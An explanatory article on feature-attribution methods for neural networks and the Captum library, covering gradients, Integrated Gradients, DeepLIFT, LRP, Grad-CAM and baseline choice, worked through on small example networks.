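# Captum and feature-attribution libraries: the methods, their implementations and the evidence on their reliability

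## What feature attribution is and the terms it needs

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and returns a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The parts might be the pixels of a photograph or the words of a film review. Engineers use these scores mostly to check whether a model relies on something it should not, and some scientists hope to use them to find unknown associations in their data. Captum is an open-source library that implements many of these methods for PyTorch, one of the main toolkits for building neural networks.

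In feature attribution, a neural network is treated as a function F from a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) to one number. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Most networks produce many numbers (a classifier with a thousand classes produces a thousand scores), so the user must first choose one as the target output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the target output, relative to some reference input. The definition does not specify what counts as a contribution, and methods differ mainly in how they define it.

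For images, people usually draw the scores as a heatmap, also called a saliency map. A common colour scheme uses red for pixels that raised the target output and blue for pixels that lowered it.

### The vocabulary

The *gradient* of F at x is a list of slopes, one per input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input alone changes slightly. For F = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, the gradient is (1.05, 10) everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient varies with x. One backward pass through the network is enough to compute it, so it gives attribution methods a starting point that requires little computation.

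A *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) is a nonlinear function used in many neural networks. It returns its input z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Its slope is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, so small changes to a negative input do not change the output.

A *logit* is the raw score a classifier gives to a class. The *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the dog logit falls to 0, the probability of cat rises to 79 per cent even though the cat logit hasn't changed. An attribution of the cat probability can therefore credit pixels that only lower the dog logit. Attributing the cat logit avoids this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey,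 2026), a survey of the field, uses the logit as the target output for classifiers with several classes.

The *baseline* is the reference input that stands for "feature absent". Sundararajan and colleagues justify it by arguing that when people blame a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. A network needs a number in every input slot, so a particular value has to represent absence, such as black for a pixel. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest that the user choose the baseline by asking which differences are of interest. For handwritten digits on a black background, they used an all-black image. For DNA sequences, they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or several shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the results across the copies.

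*Completeness* is the property that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′), where x′ is the baseline.

If a model estimates an insurance premium of 900 dollars for a customer and 600 dollars for the baseline customer, a complete attribution divides the full 300-dollar difference among the customer's characteristics. Shrikumar and colleagues call this property "summation-to-delta", and game theorists call it efficiency.

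Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), two standard methods both give each input a score of ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the scores become 0 and 1, because x₁ no longer differs from its baseline value and x₂ accounts for the whole change. Both sets of scores are calculated correctly for the same model, input and output.

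*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the scores reflect what the model does, and *plausibility* is the degree to which they match what a person would expect. Suppose a classifier recognises a kind of photograph by a watermark in the corner. A heatmap that highlights the watermark is faithful, even though it looks wrong to a person. If it highlighted the animal in the middle instead, it would be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are most concerned about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the attached explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

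They also invent a heatmap system that helps its users without being faithful. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users learn to distrust the odd-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output. So neither good results with users nor a sensible-looking heatmap establishes faithfulness. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, had already warned that people who judge methods by eye will favour maps close to their expectations.

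### Three questions behind one heatmap

Readers often take a single heatmap to show three different things: which features the output is sensitive to at this input, which features made the output differ from its value at the baseline, and which real-world factors cause the outcome that the model predicts.

Ancona and colleagues use a model of two investments to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. The capital after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, and the investor has put 100,000 dollars into x₁ and 1,000 dollars into x₂, for a final total of 115,000 dollars. The gradient is larger for x₂, so the next dollar should go there, where it will return ten dollars. But with a baseline of no investment, x₁ contributed 105,000 dollars of the total and x₂ only 10,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for x₂, which must be an error because the contributions would then not add up to the total.) Even in this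 simple linear model, sensitivity and contribution rank the two investments in opposite orders.

Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" and contribution relative to a baseline "global". These labels can be confusing because many other authors call any explanation of a single input "local" and use "global" for statements about the model as a whole.

The scores describe F, which is built only to predict, so they also don't necessarily identify causes in the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Let Y be the quantity to predict, let x₂ be a disturbance unrelated to Y, and let x₁ = Y − x₂. For instance, x₁ could be the reading of an instrument that drifts, and x₂ a separate record of the drift. The best model adds the two, F = x₁ + x₂, and recovers Y exactly.

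If Y is 5 and the drift is 2, the reading is 3 and the model outputs 3 + 2 = 5. The gradient for the drift is 1, the same as for the reading, and relative to the baseline (0, 0) the drift accounts for 2 of the 5 units of credit. In the world, the drift has no influence on Y, or even on the model's output. If the drift grows to 4, the reading falls to 1 and the sum is still 5. A change in the drift changes the output only when somebody edits the model's input by hand, setting the drift to 4 while leaving the reading at 3, which gives 7.

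Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the outcome by itself, but it helps the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature that does. Haufe and colleagues describe a more realistic example. A disease may be associated with high blood pressure but unrelated to age. Because blood pressure rises with age, a model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A clinician who saw a high score for age would naturally but wrongly conclude that age predicts the disease.

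Haufe and colleagues argue that a method which gives a nonzero score to suppressors such as the drift cannot reliably serve its purposes, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or choosing what to treat in a patient. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, treat the matter as a choice among questions. They define separately what it means for a feature to be irrelevant to a function, to a statistical relationship, to predictive accuracy, or to an outcome under intervention. On their definitions, the drift is irrelevant to Y when taken alone, relevant to Y once the reading is known, and causally irrelevant in both cases. This approach seems better, because the score of 2 is correct about F and misleads only when a reader applies it to Y.

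Ordinary causes and effects raise the same difficulty. A feature that causes the outcome, a feature that the outcome causes, and a feature that shares a cause with it can all predict it equally well, and *Feature salience* (2026) notes that a model typically cannot tell them apart. A symptom may have the highest score for a diagnosis, but treating it would change the model's output without affecting the disease. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) gives conditions under which the effect of changing a model's input matches a direct cause in the world. The risk is that unmeasured variables make the two differ.

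### Two small networks

Even with causes set aside and a baseline agreed on, there may be no obvious way to divide the credit among the input features. Two networks small enough to work through by hand show this. Both use the baseline (0, 0), where they output 0.

The "either" network is F(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), evaluated at the input (1, 1). Shrikumar and colleagues used a network of this kind to illustrate saturation, the state in which increasing the inputs no longer increases the output. The "maximum" network is F(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which returns the larger of its two inputs, evaluated at the input (2, 1).

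| Inputs present (the rest at baseline) | "Either" at (1, 1) | "Maximum" at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 2 |

The "either" network is like a lamp with two switches, each of which can light it alone. If both are on, how much of the light is due to each?

The lamp is off at the baseline and on at (1, 1), so completeness requires the two scores to sum to 1. This rules out (0, 0), even though turning off one switch changes nothing and the gradient at (1, 1) is zero for both inputs. It also rules out (1, 1), even though either switch would have been enough without the other. Both (½, ½) and (1, 0) satisfy completeness. The even split also treats alike two inputs that play the same part in the formula. The scores (1, 0) would be natural if x₁ had been switched on first, because x₂ would then have made no difference, but the network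 contains no record of the order.

In the "maximum" network, the inputs play unequal parts, and two sets of scores can be justified, each of which adds up to the output of 2. The first is (2, 0), which gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ sets the output and x₂ could take any value from 0 to 2 without changing it. The second is (1.5, 0.5), which also credits x₂ because x₂ alone would have brought the output to 1. It splits that first unit equally, since either input could have supplied it, and assigns the second unit to x₁, since only x₁ could supply it.

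Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave a problem of this sort to 52 people recruited online. Three men answer questions and together earn a profit in dollars equal to the highest score among them. They score 5, 4 and 0, so the profit is 5 dollars. Lundberg and Lee compared how participants divided the money with the results of several methods. The closest match was the Shapley value, a feature's average effect over all the orders in which the features can be added. Treating each man as a feature gives 3, 2 and 0 dollars. However, Lundberg and Lee reported only the most common answer, so it is unclear how many participants preferred another. Their test also assumes that a good explanation matches the one a person who understands the model would give, an assumption that is disputed for divisions of credit.

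People who design attribution methods also disagree about how to divide credit between inputs. One example is the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues note that at the input (1, 3), their method gives all the credit to x₁ while the Shapley value gives ½ to each input, and they call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. Shrikumar and colleagues considered the same function in the same year and found the one-sided answer misleading because it can hide that both inputs matter, so they added a rule to their method to avoid it.

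### Why the methods came to be gathered in libraries

No single answer prevailed, so researchers developed many methods. Ancona and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody could compare these methods comprehensively because researchers had posed the problem in slightly different ways, some methods did not work with every kind of network, and there was no common benchmark. Much of the code also came from computer vision, and adapting it to text or tables took work.

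The libraries DeepExplain, Alibi and InterpretML each gathered several attribution methods. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, judged these libraries' support for PyTorch models insufficient and wrote general implementations that share one interface. A Captum user can apply a second method to the same model and input with little new code and compare the scores. The user chooses the baseline, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues warn that the quality of several methods depends on that choice.

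## Methods that use gradients and backward passes

A neural network computes its output layer by layer, starting from the input. Software finds the gradient by going through the layers in reverse. It starts with the number 1 at the target output, multiplies by the slope of each operation on the way back, and adds the results wherever several routes lead to the same unit. The number that reaches each input is the slope of the output with respect to that input. This computation, called the backward pass, is also used to train networks, so every toolkit provides it. Some of the methods below use ordinary gradients, either one or an average of many. Others change the multiplication rule at certain layers, so the backward pass returns something other than the gradient.

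### Saliency: the gradient as a map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew the gradient of a deep image classifier as a map. If a class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, they reasoned, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but very close to a particular image x₀ a weighted sum approximates it well:

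F(x) ≈ F(x₀) + Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), where wᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ at x₀.

The weights wᵢ are the gradient. A pixel's saliency score is the magnitude |wᵢ|, or the largest of the three magnitudes if the pixel has three colour channels. A high saliency score means that a small change in the pixel's value would change the class score a lot.

Simonyan and colleagues used gradients to locate objects in photographs with a classifier trained only on class labels. They treated the most salient 5 per cent of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30 per cent as samples of the background, extended both regions with a colour-segmentation program, and drew a box around the resulting object region. Their error rate in a 2013 localisation contest was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winning system, which had been trained on object positions. The gradient therefore carries information about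 where objects are. This is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness, since a network may also rely on the background.

Taking the magnitude discards the sign, so the map cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Keeping the sign is easy, but the gradient has a more serious limitation, which the "either" network from the previous section shows. At the input (1, 1), the expression inside its ReLU is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the ReLU is inactive, its slope is 0, and the gradient is (0, 0). The output has saturated, meaning that small changes to the inputs don't affect it. The gradient measures this sensitivity correctly but assigns neither input any credit for the output.

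The gradient of the "maximum" network at (2, 1) is (1, 0). A small change in x₁ changes the output by the same amount, and a small change in x₂ has no effect.

### Input × gradient

The next method multiplies each slope by the value of its input:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ.

For a weighted sum, such as the two-investment model in the previous section, this product gives each input's exact contribution relative to zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains that for other networks it estimates how much the output would fall if the input were set to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same as the input falls to zero. On the "maximum" network, the scores are 2 × 1 = 2 for x₁ and 1 × 0 = 0 for x₂. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output only from 2 to 1, because x₂ is then the larger input.

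Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't fix saturation, because the score is still zero wherever the gradient is zero. It also makes scores jump suddenly. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single unit, ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.9, the output and the score are both 0. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1 but the score is 10.1. The scores add up to the output only if the unit's constant term of −10, called its *bias*, receives a score of −10.

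People adopted Gradient × Input partly because its maps look sharper than plain gradients. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) explains this by describing the multiplication by the input as a filter that does not depend on the model. Ancona and colleagues similarly found it unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph itself. For example, a bird's crisp outline in a map may just be its outline in the photograph.

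### Integrated Gradients

Saturation hides a contribution because the gradient describes only the end of the journey from baseline to input. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over the whole journey. The user moves from the baseline x′ to the input x in a straight line, so that with a black baseline the photograph fades in from darkness. The score is

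IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where α is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope of feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that feature i travels.

Completeness follows from ordinary calculus. When α rises by a tiny amount dα, feature i moves by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dα. The output changes by the sum, over all features, of each feature's movement times the slope of the output with respect to that feature. Adding up these changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′). Integrated Gradients does this addition separately for each feature, so the feature totals add up to the same difference.

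For the "either" network, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is (α, α). The output is 2α until α reaches ½ and then stays at 1. Both slopes are 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so their averages are ½ and the scores are (½, ½). For the "maximum" network, the line is (2α, α). x₁ is the larger input at every point after the start, so it alone determines the output. The slopes are therefore (1, 0) throughout, and the scores are (2, 0).

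In practice the computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m.

With m = 5 on the "either" network, the points lie at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The slopes there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each input scores 0.4 and the scores add up to 0.8 instead of 1. With m = 25, each input scores 0.48 and the sum is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the approximation within 5 per cent, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000 because the slope of its output changes so much along the line. They advise users to compare the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) and to add points if the gap is too large. This check can detect numerical errors but not a poorly chosen baseline.

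"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also uses integrated gradients to find faults in models. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In a network that classifies questions, the word "charles" counted as evidence that the expected answer was yes or no.

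Routes other than the straight line from the baseline to the input also give complete scores. In the "maximum" network, if x₁ rises from 0 to 2 before x₂ rises, x₁ scores 2 and x₂ scores 0. If x₂ rises first, each scores 1. The average over these two routes is (1.5, 0.5), the Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight line for its simplicity and for a uniqueness property that a later section covers.

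All the pixels of an image change together and in proportion along the straight path that Integrated Gradients uses. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) replaces this with a path that adapts to the model and reveals the least important features first. In its flower-pot example, fewer stray scores appear outside the pot. Another variant follows a path of decreasing blur to reduce the artefacts that come from half-faded images. Both changes make cleaner pictures, but a viewer cannot tell from them whether the missing scatter was an error of the method or a real irregularity of the model.

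### Averaging over baselines and over noise

Integrated Gradients compares the input with one baseline. *Expected gradients* averages the result over many baselines, which the user draws from the training data:

EGᵢ = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)),

with α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The scores now add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. A program can draw a new baseline and a new α each time, so it need not compute a full integral for every baseline.

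According to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, GradientSHAP, Captum's version of this method, makes several noisy copies of the input, picks a random point between a baseline and each copy, computes the gradient there, multiplies it by the difference between input and baseline, and averages the results. On the "either" network without noise, a draw of α = 0.3 gives the scores (1, 1) and a draw of α = 0.7 gives (0, 0). The average approaches (½, ½) only over many draws, so scores from few samples are unstable.

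GradientSHAP is named after SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. The documentation claims this link only for cases where the features are independent and the model is linear between the baselines and the input. The "maximum" network does not meet the linearity condition. For this network, with the baseline (0, 0) and no noise, GradientSHAP converges to (2, 0), whereas the Shapley value is (1.5, 0.5).

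*SmoothGrad* averages over noise alone. In image classifiers the gradient often varies erratically from one pixel to the next, and the map looks grainy. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the input n times, computes the attribution A each time, and returns the mean:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ Aᵢ(x + εₖ), where εₖ is the k-th sample of noise.

The attribution method A can be the plain gradient or any other method. The average approximates blurring the attribution across neighbouring inputs rather than neighbouring pixels. *VarGrad* returns the variance of the same samples instead of their mean.

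SmoothGrad helps with saturation only with enough noise. In the "either" network at (1, 1), the slopes are nonzero only when the noise lowers x₁ + x₂ below 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on each input, this happens in about 2 draws out of 10,000, and the smoothed gradient remains practically zero. With a standard deviation of 1, it happens in about 24 per cent of draws, so each input scores 0.24. But that noise is as large as the inputs themselves, and an image with so much noise would be unlike anything in the network's training data.

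VarGrad measures how much the gradient for a feature varies near the input, which is different from how much the feature contributes to the output. In the two-investment model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so VarGrad gives both investments a score of zero, including the one that supplied most of the capital.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Deconvolution began as a way to inspect *convolutional networks*. These networks slide small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of values showing how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. This grid is called a channel or feature map. Many of these networks also use *max pooling*, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of the grid.

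Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in an image activated a given unit. They set every other unit in the layer to zero and sent the activation back towards the pixels. At each layer they returned the signal to the position where max pooling had found the largest value, removed negative values, and applied the layer's filters in flipped form. In one case, nine image patches that activated the same unit seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the unit responded to grass in the background. The reconstructions also revealed artefacts caused by moving the first-layer filters in steps of four pixels. When Zeiler and Fergus used smaller filters and steps of two, the network classified more accurately.

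Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution matches the ordinary backward pass except at the ReLUs. The ordinary backward pass sends a signal back through a ReLU only if the ReLU was active during the forward pass. Deconvolution passes the signal if it is positive, whatever happened in the forward pass. *Guided backpropagation*, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, passes the signal only if both conditions hold. The table gives the signal that leaves a ReLU in the backward pass.

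| Input to the ReLU in the forward pass | Signal arriving on the way back | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| positive | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| negative | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| negative | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Striving for Simplicity* compared the methods on a network trained without max pooling. Deconvolution failed completely unless pooling layers were added back to record the positions of the largest values. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without these layers and gave cleaner pictures. But it later did badly in tests with randomised weights, so clean pictures are weak evidence that a method is reliable.

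Discarding negative signals also removes real information. In the "either" network the output is 1 minus the ReLU, so the signal that reaches the ReLU is −1. Both altered rules set this signal to zero and return (0, 0), even at inputs such as (0.2, 0.2), where raising either input raises the output by the same amount. Any feature that acts by switching off an inhibiting unit can disappear from the attributions.

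### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also changes the backward pass, to explain the difference between the network's output on an input and its output on a baseline. It first runs the baseline through the network and records every unit's activation. It then runs the input and measures the change in the value entering each unit (Δz) and in the value leaving it (Δy). Instead of the slope at one point, DeepLIFT uses a *multiplier*, which is the contribution of a change divided by the size of that change. Multipliers combine across layers by the same arithmetic as slopes, so one backward pass is enough once the activations are known.

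For a weighted sum the multiplier is simply the weight. For a ReLU or a similar function, the *Rescale rule* sets it to

m = Δy / Δz.

This is the average slope between the baseline value and the actual value. If Δz is close to zero, the program uses the ordinary slope to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

In the "either" network, the value entering the ReLU is 1 at the baseline and −1 at the input, so Δz = −2. The value leaving it falls from 1 to 0, so Δy = −1 and the multiplier is ½. Each input changes by 1, the weight into the ReLU is −1, and the weight from the ReLU to the output is −1, so each input contributes 1 × (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½. Rescale therefore gives (½, ½), the same result as Integrated Gradients, without averaging over many points. It also removes the jump in the score for ReLU(x − 10), which is 0.1 at x = 10.1.

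In the "maximum" network, the values entering and leaving the ReLU both rise from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. The first input contributes 2. The second contributes −1 through the ReLU and +1 by its direct route to the output, for a total of 0. The result is (2, 0).

The *RevealCancel rule* is the one that Shrikumar and colleagues added to avoid such one-sided answers. It separates Δz into the sum of its positive parts, Δz⁺, and the sum of its negative parts, Δz⁻. The rule then considers both orders in which the two parts could arrive. For a unit with function f and baseline value z⁰, the positive part gets

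Δy⁺ = ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻)],

and the negative part gets the same expression with plus and minus exchanged. In effect the rule computes a Shapley value for two players, the positive and the negative changes, inside each unit.

In the "maximum" network, x₁ supplies Δz⁺ = 2 and x₂ supplies Δz⁻ = −1. Adding the positive part first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 2, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1, for an average of 1.5. Adding the negative part first has no effect, and adding it second lowers the output by 1, for an average of −0.5. x₂ also contributes +1 directly, so the scores are 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. These match the Shapley values for the whole network. In larger networks, RevealCancel only approximates the Shapley values, because the program applies the rule to one unit at a time.

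Splitting the changes can also amplify noise. For example, suppose a unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (2, 2). The two changes cancel and the unit stays off, so Rescale gives both inputs 0. RevealCancel gives them +0.5 and −0.5, because x₁ alone would have switched the unit on. Those scores are probably unwanted if the unit detects a pattern that is absent from the input.

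Shrikumar and colleagues saw both effects in a 2017 experiment with artificial DNA. They inserted two short patterns, called GATA1 and TAL1 after the proteins that bind to them, into random sequences of 200 letters and trained one network to detect GATA1, TAL1, and the presence of both. For the task of detecting both, Integrated Gradients, input × gradient and Rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less, while RevealCancel did not. The maps had the least noise with Rescale in the convolutional layers, which detect the patterns, and RevealCancel in the later layer that combines them. Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input wrongly credited TAL1 for the task of detecting GATA1 alone. Shrikumar and colleagues also invented DeepLIFT, and their test favors methods that credit cooperating features, so the results support RevealCancel for that purpose but do not show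 which method is better in general.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, starts with the value of the target output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each share again until it reaches the input. The basic rule gives each unit a share in proportion to what it added to the unit above. If unit i has activation xᵢ and a weight wᵢⱼ to unit j, it added zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. The *epsilon rule* for its relevance is

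Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (sⱼ + ε·sign(sⱼ)) × Rⱼ,

where sⱼ is the total that entered unit j, including its bias. The small positive number ε prevents division by almost zero. It also absorbs a little of the relevance, so a larger ε makes the scores smaller and their sum less exact.

With a negligible ε, the "maximum" network's output of 2 splits into 1 for the direct route from x₂ and 1 for the ReLU. The ReLU's input was 2 − 1 = 1, so its share splits into 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Adding the direct share to x₂ gives (2, 0). In the "either" network, the ReLU is inactive and contributes nothing to the output of 1, so all the relevance goes to the constant 1 in the formula and the inputs get (0, 0).

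The *gamma rule* favours positive contributions. It replaces every weight w by w + γ·max(0, w), which enlarges positive weights and leaves negative ones unchanged. This is meant to stop large positive and negative shares from nearly cancelling, which makes scores erratic. The effect depends heavily on γ. On the "maximum" network, the scores are (2, 0) at γ = 0, (1.5, 0.5) at γ = ½, and almost (1, 1) when γ is very large. The scores at γ = ½ match the Shapley value only because of the numbers in this example. A user who reports LRP scores should therefore also report the rule and its parameter value.

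### Grad-CAM

The methods so far score each pixel separately. *Grad-CAM* scores regions instead, by stopping the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last one. The procedure is as follows, where Aᵏ is the grid of activations in channel k.

1. Compute the gradient of the target output with respect to every value in the layer.
2. Average this gradient over all positions in each channel to get a weight wₖ.
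3. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels together, and replace negative totals with zero: map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ).
4. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the image.

Suppose a layer has two positions and two channels. The first channel has activations (4, 0) and weight 0.5, and the second has (1, 3) and weight −1. The weighted sums are 2 − 1 = 1 and 0 − 3 = −3. The last step sets negative sums to zero, so the map is (1, 0), which hides the strong evidence against the class at the second position. Because of this step and the averaging, the scores do not satisfy completeness.

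The Grad-CAM map is also coarse. The network of Zeiler and Fergus reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 6 by 6 after its last convolutional layer, so each cell of the map would cover a block about 37 pixels wide. To recover fine detail, Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the map to the size of the image and multiplies it by the guided backpropagation scores. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this detail has the weaknesses of guided backpropagation, including the loss of negative signals.

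### When the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues showed that four of these methods have the same structure. Each multiplies the input, or its difference from the baseline, by a backward signal, and the methods differ in what they use as the slope of a nonlinear unit. For a unit with function f and input z, input × gradient uses the slope f′(z). Epsilon-LRP uses the ratio f(z)/z. DeepLIFT Rescale uses the average slope between the unit's baseline value and its current value. Integrated Gradients averages the true gradient of the whole network along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

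Several equivalences follow.

- In a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, epsilon-LRP equals input × gradient, provided that ε is negligible and the biases count in the totals. For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, exactly the slope.
- Epsilon-LRP equals DeepLIFT Rescale with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every nonlinear unit returns 0 for an input of 0. All the baseline activations are then zero, and the average slope from the baseline is f(z)/z.
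- In a linear model all four methods agree, given the same zero baseline and no bias.

The results for the two small networks fit this pattern.

| Method | "Either" at (1, 1) | "Maximum" at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Input × gradient | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Epsilon-LRP | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (½, ½) | (2, 0) |
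| DeepLIFT Rescale | (½, ½) | (2, 0) |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | (½, ½) | (1.5, 0.5) |

The "either" network has a bias inside its ReLU, which breaks the condition for LRP to match DeepLIFT. LRP and DeepLIFT agree on the "maximum" network, which has no such bias.

Because of these equivalences, agreement between two methods does not always count as independent evidence. If input × gradient and epsilon-LRP produce the same map for a ReLU network, the program has only done the same calculation twice. Users can still learn about the model from agreement. Ancona and colleagues found that all the methods coincided on a very shallow classifier of film reviews, and concluded that the classifier added up the contributions of individual words almost independently of context.

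When these conditions don't hold, the methods can give very different scores. The sigmoid function f(z), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, returns about 0.5 for an input near 0. At z = 0.01 its slope is about 0.25, but the ratio f(z)/z, which epsilon-LRP uses in place of the slope, is about 50. Epsilon-LRP therefore concentrated its scores on a few features in sigmoid networks and produced meaningless maps.

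In the experiments of Ancona and colleagues, DeepLIFT Rescale usually stayed close to Integrated Gradients and took much less computation. It can be inaccurate for networks that multiply activations together, such as the LSTM, an older kind of text network with multiplying gates. For example, the function F = ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂), which is close to one of theirs, outputs 2 × 2 = 4 at the input (3, 2) and 0 at a zero baseline, so the scores should add up to 4. If the program applies Rescale to the ReLUs and the ordinary slope to the multiplication, each input scores 4, for a total of 8. Integrated Gradients gives about 2.67 and 1.33, which add up to 4. The error comes from leaving out a separate rule for products, which the 2016 version of DeepLIFT by Shrikumar and colleagues included and which restores the correct sum.

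DeepLIFT can also give different scores to two networks that always produce the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed such a pair:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, f and g both output 1. Rescale gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, because the two networks subtract the 1 at different stages. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, since it uses only the gradient of the whole function. This is a disadvantage of DeepLIFT for someone who wants to explain what the model computes.

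### Choosing the baseline

Integrated Gradients, expected gradients and DeepLIFT all need a baseline. Input × gradient implicitly uses zero as its baseline. The meaning of zero depends on the preprocessing. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average image from every photograph before passing it to their network, so an input of all zeros represents the average image, not a black one.

A black image is a common baseline for image inputs, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it because it contains no objects. However, a pixel's score includes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero when the pixel and the baseline are both black, so a black pixel gets a score of zero however the network uses it. If a classifier recognises a penguin by its black back, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline will give the blackest parts of the back a score of zero. A white baseline causes the same problem for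 the white belly.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined several baselines for image classifiers, and the assumption behind each, in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. They connect the choice of baseline to the more general problem of defining what it means for a feature to be missing. A black pixel is not a missing pixel, because objects can be black. Sarpong and Commey reduce the choice to the question "Compared to what?" The usual baselines each compare the input with something different, and each has its own blind spot.

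| Baseline | What the scores explain | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | Why the output differs from that for a dark, empty picture | Black pixels get zero credit |
| Blurred copy of the image | What the edges and textures add to the rough layout and colours | Smooth areas, such as a clear sky, get almost no credit |
| Mean of the training data | Why the output differs from that for the average input | Features at their average value get zero credit, and the average may resemble no real input |
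| Samples from the training data | Why the output differs from the average output over real inputs | Scores depend on which samples the user draws, and background may get too much credit |

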